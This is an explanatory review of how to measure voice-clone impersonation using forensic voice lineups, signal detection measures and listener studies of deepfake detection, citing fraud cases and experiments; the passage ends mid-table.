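# Measuring how well AI can impersonate a particular person's voice: evaluation by voice lineup

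## What it means for a machine to impersonate a particular voice

Voice cloning is the use of AI to produce speech that sounds like a particular real person. A voice clone can speak sentences that the person never spoke. Studios use clones for dubbing, and people who have lost their speech use them to talk in a likeness of their old voice. Fraudsters and political operatives use them too. In January 2024, Democratic voters, estimated to number in the tens of thousands, got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that the clone's maker, a magician and hypnotist, received $150 for the job and used a commercial service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month.

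The quality of a voice clone depends on who listens, on the recordings, and on what the listener has to decide. One candidate for a standard test is the voice lineup (a voice parade in Britain), which police use when a witness heard a suspect without seeing him. The witness listens to several voices and either picks one or answers that none of them is the voice they heard. A researcher can test a clone the same way, by placing it among other voices and counting how often listeners pick it as the voice of the real person, the target.

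### Two ways to copy a voice

To make text-to-speech software speak in the target's voice, the user supplies a reference recording of the target. In their survey *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) sort the methods by how they use this recording. In speaker adaptation, developers fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the target's speech. Few-shot cloning does this with a few seconds to five minutes of audio. Zero-shot cloning requires no training on the target's speech. Instead, the finished model takes a short clip as an input alongside the text and imitates the voice in the clip.

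*Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes a zero-shot system that needs between 3 and 30 seconds of reference audio. A codec, which is a program that compresses sound, divides the recording into 12.5 frames a second and turns each frame into 37 tokens. One token mainly encodes what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 encode how it sounds. The model receives the reference's tokens followed by the text, then continues the sequence one frame at a time. For each frame, it predicts the content token and a smaller network fills in the 36 acoustic tokens. The codec then converts the tokens into a waveform. During training, the model had to predict a recording from its transcript and a separate voice reference, so it learned to reproduce the sound of the reference in new words. Such tools are easy to obtain, since Mistral published its model's weights and the Qwen Team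 released, under a permissive open-source license, models that clone a voice from three seconds of audio (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026).

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text, and it keeps the words but changes the speaker. In *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an encoder first compresses the source speech. The software then extracts a detailed record of how the sound spectrum changes over time and a single summary of the speaker's voice from a recording of the target. A converter uses both to rewrite the compressed source, and a decoder produces the sound. The system can do this in short chunks, with little delay, while the source speaker is still talking, which is what an impostor needs on a live call.

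Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) note in *Discl-VC* that most conversion systems struggle to reproduce the target's distinctive way of speaking, as opposed to the timbre of the voice. A listener who knows the target by her rhythm and intonation may therefore reject a conversion that a stranger would accept. Azzuni and El Saddik reserve the word "cloning" for text-to-speech. The distinction matters less for measurement, since the listener hears only the output, so "voice clone" here covers the output of both methods.

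### Realness, identity and effect

People who call a voice clone "convincing" may mean that it sounds human (realness), that it sounds like the person it imitates (identity), or that it makes someone act (effect). A clip can succeed on one of these and fail on another.

A cloned voice can sound real without sounding like the person it copies. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested clones from two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. They played 250 crowdworkers pairs of clips, one a recording of a real speaker and the other a clone of the same speaker, and asked how natural each sounded. Neither the recordings nor the clones were consistently rated more natural. The researchers also played 26 interviewees clones of their own voices. One laughed at her Speechify clone because, she recalled, "I was like, who is that?" Others complained that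 the service had flattened their accent or given them the wrong one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups heard different clips and the interviewees were judging their own voices, which is an odd task. Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026), in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, found a similar gap in the output of one small system, LinaSpeech. Software that predicts listeners' quality ratings gave it more than 4 points out of 5. Human listeners who compared its output with the original speakers rated the similarity at only 40 out of 100 for speakers who do not identify as cisgender, and 59 for a comparison group.

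Barrington and colleagues supply the opposite case, in which a clone can pass for the speaker but still be recognized as artificial. They cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and ran two experiments on separate groups of about 300 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The other group heard single clips, labeled each one real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 61% of the clones.

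Judgments of a voice's naturalness and its similarity to the original speaker often rise and fall together, which helps explain why people confuse them. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, 2025), one group rated the naturalness of clones of three speakers and another rated their similarity to the original. ElevenLabs matched human speech on both scales, and two open-source systems fell short on both. A researcher who tested only those three systems might conclude that one scale was enough.

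Whether an impersonation achieves its purpose is an indirect measure of how closely it sounds like the person. In February 2025 Milan prosecutors were investigating an alleged gang that had used an AI-generated voice of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask rich Italians for money, supposedly to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) names the designer Giorgio Armani and Prada's chief executive, Patrizio Bertelli, among those the gang contacted. Four of the targets had filed complaints when ANSA published *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025). Of those four, only the oilman Massimo Moratti had paid, sending almost one million euros. The other three may have doubted the voice, or believed it and doubted the request, so whether they paid doesn't show whether the voice convinced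 them.

The sound of a voice may matter little to whether an impersonation succeeds. In a call to a Ferrari executive, the caller imitated the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* reports that the executive noticed slight inconsistencies in tone and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended days earlier. The caller hung up. The question would have exposed the caller even if the copy of Vigna's voice had been flawless, and a cruder copy might have fooled someone who did not think to ask it. A voice lineup measures only whether a voice passes as a particular person's, not whether the deception would succeed.

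### Why identity is hard to judge in real speech

Listeners do not always accept the real speaker, so they would not always accept a perfect clone either. *Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018) reviews the reasons a speaker can be hard to recognise. People raise their pitch when they talk to infants and pets, and speak louder and stretch their vowels over background noise. They sound different when reading aloud than in conversation. Colds, tiredness, strong emotion and age also change the voice. One person's voice is therefore better thought of as a range of sounds than as a single sound, and a stranger does not know how far the range extends.

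In one sorting experiment that the review describes, listeners received 30 clips, each about three seconds long, from a television show they had never seen, and grouped them by speaker. The clips came from two speakers, but the listeners thought they heard between four and nine. They seldom grouped clips of different people together, and mostly erred by splitting one person into several. Lavan and colleagues call the missing skill "telling people together", as opposed to telling them apart, and argue that voice research had neglected it by using tidy recordings from a single session. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* reports another sorting task, in which listeners who did not know the two speakers thought they heard a median of nine people, and one listener thought there were fifteen.

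Free sorting may exaggerate the problem, since a doubtful listener can open a new group without penalty. In *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, listeners did better than the researchers had expected on tasks designed to be hard, especially with familiar voices. Still, the difficulty also appears when listeners hear just two clips. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, collected same-or-different judgments on the voices of 100 public figures from 1,290 listeners. For pairs of real clips, with no AI-generated or altered speech, 91% of answers were "same" when both clips came from one recording, but only 69% were when they came from two different recordings of one speaker.

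In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, by contrast, the median listener matched real clips of one speaker 100% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from the recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers all answered a fixed set of prompts through one web application, whereas Tang and Groh cut their clips from interviews and podcasts. A clone's score therefore has to be compared with the real voice's score under the same conditions. Tang and Groh's listeners accepted clones as the source speaker in 59% of answers, which is a poor result compared with 100% but a fairly good one compared with 69%.

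### Hits, false alarms and d′

The percentage of "same" answers depends on both a listener's ability to tell voices apart and their readiness to say "same". Someone who always says "same" will accept every real recording and every clone without showing any skill. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates ability from readiness.

Suppose that the task is to decide whether two clips have the same speaker. A hit is a "same" answer to a pair that does have the same speaker. A false alarm is a "same" answer to a pair that does not. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

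d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. When hits and false alarms are equally frequent, d′ is 0 and the listener cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. The response criterion, c, captures the leaning:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

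A value of 0 means no leaning. With hits defined as above, a negative value means a leaning towards "same" and a positive value a leaning towards "different".

In Tang and Groh's tests with real recordings, the hit rate was 69% and the false alarm rate, for pairs of different speakers, was 26%. If we treat all the listeners as a single person, z(69%) is about 0.50 and z(26%) about −0.64, so d′ is 1.14 and c is 0.07. This means moderate ability to tell voices apart and almost no bias toward either answer. A more trusting listener with the same d′ but a criterion of −0.5 would have 86% hits and 47% false alarms. Such listeners would answer "same" to a clone much more often, even though the clone was no better.

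The same arithmetic applies to judging whether a voice sounds human. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked 50 listeners to label voices as human or AI-generated. The listeners called 58% of the clones human, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing that they called only 62% of the real voices human. With a hit defined as a real voice labeled human, average d′ was 0.10, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and the criterion was −0.29, meaning that listeners leaned towards answering "human".

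A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z. More than half of Barrington and colleagues' listeners answered "same" to every real pair from one speaker, so computing an individual d′ for them requires first adjusting the rates away from the extremes.

### Speaker embeddings

Software compares voices differently. A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Developers train the network on recordings labeled by speaker, until recordings of one speaker land close together and recordings of different speakers land further apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

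cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of both lists, so that only their direction counts. The result runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two lists point the same way. Barrington and colleagues used a network that produces 192-number embeddings to match each of their speakers with the most similar-sounding other speaker, and the average similarity of these matches was 0.6. Embeddings are also used in automatic speaker verification, which accepts a claimed identity when the similarity is high enough. Cloning systems use them too, as in X-VC's summary of the target's voice. The labels behind an embedding record who spoke, not who a listener would think was speaking.

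### What a lineup adds to a yes-or-no question

In the simplest identity test, a listener hears a clip and says whether it is a particular person's voice; a lineup is harder. *Is It Possible to Identify a Criminal by Voice Alone?*, a 2021 introduction for young readers, describes a typical lineup in which a witness hears nine recordings of about a minute each. One is of the suspect, and eight are of foils, other people who sound like him. The witness may decline to choose.

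When asked whether a single clip is the target's voice, a listener may say yes because the speaker sounds like a woman of about the right age with the right regional accent. If the foils, the other voices in the lineup, share those features, the listener has to rely on something more particular to the target.

A lineup also has a known baseline for guessing. A listener who picks at random from nine voices will choose any given one 11% of the time. A yes-or-no question has no such baseline, because a listener who hears no difference may say yes almost always or almost never.

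The "none" option lets a listener who recognizes nobody reject the clone. Without it, the listener must name the closest voice, and a mediocre clone can win by being the least bad match. Answers still depend on the listener's response criterion, since cautious people answer "none" more readily. Researchers therefore also run target-absent lineups, which leave out the target's voice, and count how often listeners pick somebody anyway.

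## How police voice lineups are built and run

Voice lineup procedure in England and Wales grew out of a fatal arson in London. A witness had overheard his landlord arranging for a younger man to set fire to a house, and a woman died in a fire there that night. The witness claimed to know the younger man's voice. As Nolan describes in *A recent voice parade* (2003), the police played the witness clips of the suspect and of similar young men from London's Asian community, all cut from police interviews, and he picked the suspect. Nolan, a phonetician, and John McFarlane, then a detective sergeant, turned the method into guidelines, which the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, circulated in 2003.

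Before police had a separate procedure for voices, a witness at an ordinary identity parade could ask the people in the line to speak. The police had chosen those people for their looks, so the suspect could be the only one with the right accent, and no one could tell afterwards whether the witness had recognised the face or the voice. McDougall, Saunders and Smith recount this history in *The ‘IVIP’ Project* and argue for stronger rules. The 2003 guidelines on voice lineups are only advice, and a lineup that departs from them can still go before a jury. Few officers use the guidelines. Only four of the 43 police forces could confirm that they had held a voice lineup between 2005 and 2015, and only 5% of 58 officers surveyed in 2023 knew the guidelines existed. A voice lineup costs several thousand pounds, compared with a few hundred for a video lineup of faces.

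The 2003 guidelines were still current when McDougall and colleagues wrote their article, in 2024 or later (it cites a court case from that year). They were working with the police to revise the guidelines. They recommend shortening each clip from 60 seconds to 15, but would keep the nine voices, the way the officer plays them and the plain instruction to the witness.

### From interview tape to lineup

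British police record all their interviews with suspects, and the voices in a lineup come from these recordings. McDougall, a phonetician who prepares lineups for real cases, describes the steps in *Ear-catching versus eye-catching* (2021). The phonetician first listens to the suspect's interview. If his accent or manner of speaking is very unusual, she advises against a lineup, since he would stand out among any foils. Otherwise, an officer sends her at least 20 interviews from unrelated cases, with people of similar age and ethnic, regional and social background. As foils, she picks the eight speakers whose accent, pitch, intonation and speed make the fairest comparison.

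Because the foils' clips also come from interviews, everyone in the lineup is speaking in the same situation. That wasn't true in a robbery case that reached the Court of Appeal in 1997, where eleven foils read aloud an extract from the defendant's interview and the defendant's clip came from the interview itself. McDougall and colleagues point out that people can tell reading from natural speech fairly easily. The court accepted the evidence even though the witness could have identified the defendant by noticing who wasn't reading.

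The phonetician then cuts each interview into short fragments, such as "yeah", "I don't know" and "about half past three", and splices them into a 60-second collage. She leaves out anything about the crime and jumbles the fragments so that no story emerges, because a witness might otherwise pick a man for mentioning the right street.

A "mock witness test" checks for clues the phonetician has missed. People unconnected with the case read a short summary of it, listen to the nine clips and rate, from 1 to 9, how likely it is that the police were questioning each speaker about that crime. If the suspect's average rating is extreme, something in his clip sets him apart from the other speakers. McDougall adds a check in which listeners rate how different each pair of voices sounds.

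She prepares three versions of the lineup, each in a different random order, because a voice's position affects how often listeners pick it. In *Earwitnesses*, Zetterholm, Sarwar and colleagues gave listeners a lineup of six foils and no target, and the later positions drew more wrong picks, whichever foils occupied them. An officer plays the clips, labeled only with letters, and the witness hears all nine before answering. The officer also tells the witness that the perpetrator may or may not be among the voices, since a witness who assumes the police have caught the right man will look for the closest match.

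The Dutch researchers Rietveld and Broeders used a shorter lineup of six speakers in *Testing the Fairness of Voice Identity Parades*, which compared ways of measuring how alike the voices in a lineup sound. Fewer foils are easier to find, but a witness who guesses is then more likely to pick an innocent suspect, which is why McDougall and colleagues want to keep nine voices. No international standard had emerged by 2002, when Broeders, Cambier-Langeveld and Vermeulen complained in *Arranging a voice lineup in a foreign language* that guidelines proposed in 1999 had met with no response and that debate had almost stopped.

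### Why researchers leave the target out

A police lineup always contains the suspect, but the police do not know whether he is the person the witness heard. If he is innocent, the lineup is target-absent and the right answer is "none". Researchers can create lineups with and without the target, and they know which kind each listener heard.

Smith, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Voice parade procedures*, played 92 people half a minute of a man discussing a crime on the telephone. The listeners did not know a lineup would follow. They did a word search for five minutes, then heard nine voices twice and either picked one or said the perpetrator was not present. A random guess among the ten options would be right 10% of the time. When the perpetrator was in the lineup, 39% of listeners picked him. When he was absent, 6% said so and everyone else picked an innocent man.

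About four in ten listeners picked the target's voice when it was in the lineup. They may all have recognized it, but some could have been guessing, since nearly all listeners picked someone even when the target was absent. Calculating sensitivity therefore requires both the hit rate from target-present lineups and the false-alarm rate from target-absent lineups, where every pick is wrong.

These listeners mistook a stranger for the man they had heard, which is the opposite of the mistake in the sorting experiments, where listeners heard two speakers and thought there were many. Smith, Roeser and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating Earwitness Identification Procedures* (2023) that listeners attribute any mismatch with their memory to the normal variation in one person's voice. The task probably matters too, since people come to a lineup to find a culprit.

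A simpler procedure is to play the witness only the suspect's voice. Yarmey (2003) compared the two methods with people who had spoken to a young woman about five minutes earlier, either face to face or by telephone. Some heard one recording, of either the woman or a foil who sounded very like her. Others heard six voices, with or without hers. Identification was poor in both settings, but listeners were significantly less likely to mistake the most similar foil for the woman when they heard her among six voices than when they heard her alone. This is partly because some of the wrong picks go to the other five voices, but the lineup still protects an innocent person who happens to sound like the culprit.

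### How strongly to warn the witness

If witnesses pick somebody almost regardless of who is in the lineup, one possible remedy is a stronger warning. Smith and colleagues tested this on 533 volunteers. Each heard a minute of one speaker, spent five minutes on a word search, and then heard a single nine-voice lineup with 15-second clips. Half received the standard warning that the perpetrator might not be present. The other half received a strong warning, which added that picking someone when the perpetrator is absent could lead to a wrongful conviction. The researchers also compared serial lineups, the British police method, in which listeners decide after hearing all the voices, with sequential lineups, in which they answer yes or no after each voice.

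| Lineup and warning | Target present: picked target | Target present: picked foil | Target present: answered "not present" | Target absent: picked someone | Target absent: answered "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, standard | 47% | 44% | 9% | 86% | 14% |
| Serial, strong | 45% | 34% | 21% | 73% | 27% |
| Sequential, standard | 38% | 58% | 5% | 85% | 15% |
| Sequential, strong | 47% | 48% | 5% | 74% | 26% |

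With the two kinds of lineup combined, the strong warning cut wrong picks in target-absent lineups from 85% to 73%. It did not reduce correct picks, which went from 43% to 46%. Still, Smith and colleagues concluded that the warning had made listeners more cautious without making them better at telling the target from an innocent suspect.

The disagreement comes from how foils were treated. In their signal detection analysis, the researchers left out listeners who picked a foil when the target was present, because such a pick cannot convict an innocent suspect. Among the remaining listeners, the share who picked the target fell from 86% to 79%. Leaving out foil picks is sensible in a study of police evidence, but researchers studying voice clones should count them, because a listener who picks a foil over the clone has given a useful answer.

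Smith and colleagues recommended considering stronger warnings to protect innocent suspects, but a later experiment by the same research project gave evidence against them. It compared the standard warning, the strong one and a "very strong" one, which added that recognizing voices can be very difficult and that witnesses should make an identification only if very sure. McDougall and colleagues report, without giving figures, that stronger wording again produced more correct rejections when the target was absent, but this time also produced fewer correct picks when he was present. After either of the stronger warnings, listeners distinguished the target from the foils no better than chance. The project now recommends simply telling witnesses that the perpetrator may or may not be present.

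### One decision or nine

A serial lineup is difficult because the witness has to remember the original voice while listening to eight or more others, and may start comparing the clips with one another. A sequential lineup should help if it makes witnesses compare each voice with their memory of the culprit instead.

Smith, Bird and colleagues ran the first direct test in their second experiment, with 91 listeners. They found that 39% picked the target from sequential lineups and 17% from serial ones. When the target was absent, 17% correctly rejected the sequential lineup and 10% the serial one. These results favour sequential lineups, but each percentage comes from fewer than 25 people, and only nine people picked the target from sequential lineups, against four from serial ones.

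That finding did not hold in the larger experiment with 533 listeners, where 42% picked the target from sequential lineups and 46% from serial ones, and 21% correctly rejected the target-absent lineup in each format. Smith and colleagues still found moderate evidence of higher sensitivity in sequential lineups, which seemed to come mainly from listeners who had received the strong warning.

The researchers then tested whether the number of hearings explained the conflict. Serial listeners had heard all the voices twice in the smaller experiment, which might have confused them, but only once in the larger one. Another 108 people therefore heard the serial lineup twice. Of those whose lineup contained the target, 45% picked him, compared with 47% after a single hearing. The second hearing was therefore unlikely to be the cause, and the researchers attributed the earlier advantage mostly to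 noisy data. The project's further experiments, in which sequential listeners could say yes to several voices and choose between them at the end, also found no difference in accuracy, so the case for changing the police method is weak.

In the sequential lineups of the experiments with 91 and 533 listeners, only the first "yes" counted, and in the larger experiment it also ended the lineup. Police could not stop a lineup early like that, because a witness who said yes to the second voice would never hear a suspect whose voice came seventh.

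### Confidence and ability

Witnesses who sound certain are persuasive in court, so researchers have asked whether confidence is a sign of accuracy. In *Voice parade procedures*, listeners rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and their ratings stayed near the middle of the scale whether they were right or wrong. Listeners in the later study were much more confident, averaging about 8 out of 10 after a serial lineup with the standard warning, although most of those who heard a target-absent lineup had picked an innocent man. In some conditions, people who were right were also more confident, but the link was unreliable. Smith and colleagues' volunteers may have expected to do well, since they belonged to a database of people who took part in recognition research and had scored above average on a face memory test.

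The kind of speech in the clips affects both accuracy and overconfidence. In another paper called *Earwitnesses*, Sarwar, Allwood and Zetterholm (2014) had 199 people listen to two men planning a burglary and then try to identify one of them among six speakers. Some listeners heard the six read from a book, and others heard them talk with a partner. The listeners who heard reading were more accurate and less overconfident, although the researchers had reason to expect conversation to work better because the original was a conversation.

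In 2010, Zetterholm, Sarwar and Allwood published an early report on about 80 of the listeners under the same main title. Among those who heard read clips, 32% picked the target. Among those who heard conversation, 14% did, which is no better than guessing. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Average confidence was 55% in both groups. The researchers suspect that reading displays more of a voice's range. All these lineups contained the target, so they could not test whether reading also helps listeners to reject a lineup without him.

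Witnesses also differ in ability. Schäfer (2023), in *The Individual Lay Listener as a Variable in Speaker Individualisation Tasks*, tested 250 people with no training in phonetics. A hundred had to tell unfamiliar voices apart. Another hundred tried to recognize voices from memory, knowing that a test was coming, and fifty did so without expecting a test. Scores varied widely, and four people did so much better than the rest that Schäfer calls them "super recognisers".

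If a witness picks the suspect from nine voices, the jury knows that someone guessing would probably have picked another voice or none, but it does not know whether this witness is good at recognizing voices. Schäfer proposes giving earwitnesses a screening test so that a court could consider the witness's ability when weighing the pick.

### Which safeguards a test of a machine needs

A researcher who puts a voice clone in a lineup should keep the target-absent trials. Without them, a high score for the clone could come from listeners who pick the nearest match every time. Every listener should get the same instruction, worded as neutrally as the one the police use. A stronger warning could lower the clone's score just by making listeners more cautious, and studies with different wordings would not be comparable.

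The order of the voices is easier to control in a laboratory than in a police station. Software can shuffle the voices for each listener, whereas the police use three fixed orders. Each listener should also hear every voice before the trial ends. Otherwise, a clone that comes late in the lineup will be picked less often, because some listeners will choose an earlier voice before hearing it.

Matching the clips needs particular care because many clones come from text-to-speech software. A clone reading a polished sentence among people chatting in interviews would repeat the mistake of the 1997 robbery lineup. The researcher can have every speaker read the same text, or make the clone say something people would say in conversation. A version of the mock witness test would also help. If people who have never heard the target can pick out the clone as the odd one, they are relying on something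 other than the target's identity.

Other parts of the procedure deal with the weakness of memory. A witness usually hears a stranger once, without expecting a test, and attends the lineup much later. Experimenters imitate this by concealing the purpose of the study, distracting people before the lineup and giving each person only one lineup. Yarmey found that witnesses did better when they were forewarned. A test of a clone needs none of this unless researchers want to know whether the clone would fool someone who had heard the target only once. They can instead recruit people who already know the voice, or play a recording of the target just before the lineup, so that a wrong answer is less likely to be a failure of memory.

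A clone test also has no innocent suspect to protect, so the researcher doesn't need to warn of wrongful convictions. The researcher can record new clips for foils instead of relying on police interviews, knows who is speaking in every clip, and can collect hundreds of answers, whereas a court may have one witness of unknown ability. Differences in listeners' ability still matter in a small study. With ten listeners, one super recognizer can move the result by ten percentage points. Using enough listeners and assigning them at random to the real voice or the clone keeps a difference between the groups from being mistaken for a difference between the voices.

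## What deepfake listening studies have measured and what distorts their results

Most experiments on voice clones use a simpler test than a lineup. The listener hears one clip and says whether it is real, or hears two clips and says whether the same person is speaking. Researchers often summarize the answers with a single percentage for how well people detect deepfakes (speech, images or video that AI has generated or altered and that could fool someone). That percentage depends heavily on what listeners had to decide and which clips they heard, and it may have little to do with whether a clone passes for a particular person.

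Early estimates of how well listeners detect audio deepfakes were fairly high. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) describes an online game in which players judged whether a clip was fake or authentic and then learned the answer. It reports that they were right 80% of the time. In a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues, summarized in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026), listeners caught about 73% of fakes in both English and Mandarin, but the experiment used only one speaker for each language. *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) also reports 73%. Other averages are lower. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo and colleagues, 2025) reports 59%, and a meta-analysis of 56 papers found 62% for audio and 55.5% for all media together.

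The experiments used different fakes, speakers and instructions, so these numbers don't show a trend. Accounts of a single result also vary. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes accuracy in the Mai experiment as approaching chance, although it was 73% and guessing would have produced 50%.

### Three studies of more recent systems

For their tests of identity and realness, Barrington and colleagues recorded 220 speakers, each answering 32 prompts. They gave ElevenLabs each speaker's first two recordings and used it to produce a cloned version of every answer. In the identity experiment, 304 listeners each heard 40 pairs of clips, and the two clips in a pair always contained different words. The median rate of "same person" answers was 100% for two real clips of one speaker, 83% for a speaker and their clone, and 11% for two real people with similar voices.

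When a real clip was paired with a clone of somebody else, the median rate of "same" answers was only 4%, so listeners were not accepting clones indiscriminately. Clones were still less convincing than real voices. While 59% of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, only 27% did so for every pair that included a clone of the speaker. In the realness experiment, where half the clips were clones, 300 other listeners correctly labeled 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones.

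Lavan and colleagues tested only realness and found that clones sounded about as real as people. They took 40 human voices from a database of read speech and cloned each from about four minutes of recordings, again with ElevenLabs. Every voice, human or cloned, read one sentence. The 50 listeners first rated how trustworthy and dominant the voices sounded. The researchers then told them that some voices were AI-generated and asked them to rate how real each one sounded, from 0 to 100, and to label it human or AI-generated. The average realness rating was 57.6 for the human voices and 56.6 for the clones. Listeners labeled the human voices human 62% of the time and the clones human 58% of the time.

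The same researchers tested 40 "generic" voices, which ElevenLabs had generated without copying anyone. Listeners called only 41% of these human. When another 50 people heard all three kinds of voice together, they called 72% of the human voices human, compared with 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices. Lavan and colleagues were looking for a voice equivalent of "hyperrealism", an effect in which people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than real ones. They did not find it on average, although listeners rated some clones as more real than the voices they were copied from.

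Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated the 2021 game with a far larger collection of fakes. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on real clips and on the output of 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. The researchers gathered the judgments in 2025 and 2026, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)* (2026), a page from the German institute that hosts the game. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% in 2021 to 71.2%, but accuracy on real clips dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong read this as a "skepticism shift", in which people hear the flaws in fakes as well as before but increasingly distrust real speech. The detection software used in the game was right about 95% of the time in both studies.

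### Asking about realness when the question is impersonation

A clone can sound like its original without sounding real, and vice versa, so researchers who ask only whether a clip is real will count some excellent likenesses as failures and some poor ones as successes. A reader who saw only Barrington and colleagues' realness experiment could conclude that the clones usually failed, but the identity experiment suggests that they usually succeeded. Lavan and colleagues never asked whether a clone sounded like its original, so their result doesn't show that the clones were good impersonations. Müller and colleagues introduced their 2021 detection game as a study of deepfakes that imitate someone's voice, but no player had to say whose voice it was, so its results don't show that either.

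Researchers who want to measure impersonation should therefore ask listeners who is speaking. They can also ask whether the voice is real, preferably using a separate group of listeners, as Barrington and colleagues did, because someone who has just been trying to spot AI voices will listen differently when asked about identity.

### Telling listeners that some voices are fake

Asking people whether a voice is real warns them that it may be fake, which directs their attention to flaws they would otherwise ignore. In *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024) hid the purpose of their experiment by telling 31 people that they were testing voice messages on WhatsApp and having them play a game. A narrator sent each person five messages, each with three statements about a country, and the person had to reply with the false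 statement. One of the five messages was a deepfake of the narrator's voice.

Nobody reacted to the fake message during the game. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people remarked on its poorer sound, but only one mentioned anything that suggested a deepfake. When the researchers then revealed that one of the messages was fake, 84% of the participants identified it. Twelve people who worked with deepfakes had rated the clip only 3 out of 5.

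The gap is so large partly because the two questions differed. Before the reveal, participants had to volunteer a suspicion, but afterwards they only had to choose among five messages, which gave them a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Most participants were also young acquaintances of the researchers. Still, many had heard the defect and taken it for an ordinary bad recording, so the warning probably changed how they interpreted the sound more than what they heard.

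Researchers testing whether listeners can identify a speaker don't need to warn them that some voices may be fake, and Barrington and colleagues didn't. If researchers must ask whether a voice is real, they can use a cover story, as Malinka and colleagues did, and ask the question at the end. Each participant then gives only one unwarned answer, so the method needs many participants.

Subtler hints seem to matter less, though the evidence is limited. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, had 47 people act as moderators on a social media platform and mark any portion of a clip that sounded artificial. Half were told that the clips came from a promising new technology, and half that they came from someone attacking the platform. Participants also saw either pleasant or unpleasant pictures before the clips, and a random half of the clips were labeled as coming from a verified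 source. None of these hints had a reliable overall effect on accuracy. However, all the participants knew they were looking for artificial speech, which may have masked the effects of the weaker hints.

Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners marked only 8% of the audio in wholly synthetic clips, but rated those clips lower in quality than real ones. The researchers conclude that people sense a difference but fail to act on it. The answer format may partly explain the 8% figure. Participants could mark a stretch of audio or flag a single moment, and a flag counted as only about 0.4 seconds of a clip more than ten seconds long. A listener who correctly suspected the whole clip but flagged it only once would have been scored as missing nearly all of it.

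### Playing as many fakes as real voices

In the three main studies, about half the clips in the realness test were fake, except in Lavan and colleagues' combined experiment, where two thirds were. People who notice or expect this mix will answer "AI" more often than they would in ordinary life, where most voices they hear are human.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) may have observed this effect in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. Thirty Mandarin speakers labeled 297 sentences as human or AI-generated, listened for about 12 minutes to stories labeled with the right answer, and then judged another 297 sentences. Two thirds of the material was AI-generated. Sensitivity to human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, which was not statistically significant, but the response criterion shifted markedly towards "AI". The researchers suggest that the labels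 had taught people how common the AI voices were. Another possibility they raise is that listeners had learned something about the sound and become more cautious. Brain recordings did show differences between human and AI speech that had been absent before the training.

A balanced mix of real and cloned voices also makes detection look more useful than it is. Suppose that one voice in a hundred is a clone and that listeners flag 61% of clones and 33% of real voices, as they did in the study by Barrington and colleagues. Fewer than 2% of the flagged voices would then be clones. In practice, people would flag fewer voices, but they would also miss more clones.

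Researchers can measure how much the mix of human and AI-generated recordings affects listeners' answers by varying it. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* describes a listening test in which each participant judges 15 recordings that may be all human, all AI-generated or, more usually, a mixture. A participant who assumes an even split will often be wrong, and researchers can use the all-human sets to measure how often people suspect a real voice when no recording is AI-generated.

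### Percent correct and the case for growing skepticism

Percent correct hides any bias towards one answer, and it also depends on the format of the test. In another experiment by Malinka and colleagues, 85 people heard the real and fake versions of the same words side by side and had to pick the fake. An unbiased listener with a d′ of 1 would get 76% right in that format but only 69% when judging clips one at a time, so averaging scores from the two formats would be misleading.

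The table below presents the realness results using the same measures for each study. Hits are real voices that listeners called real, so a negative criterion means listeners leaned towards answering "real". The last two columns show the published averages across listeners for Lavan and colleagues. For the other studies, these values are calculated from the overall rates, as if all listeners were one person.

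| Study | Fakes | Real voices called real | Fakes called real | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
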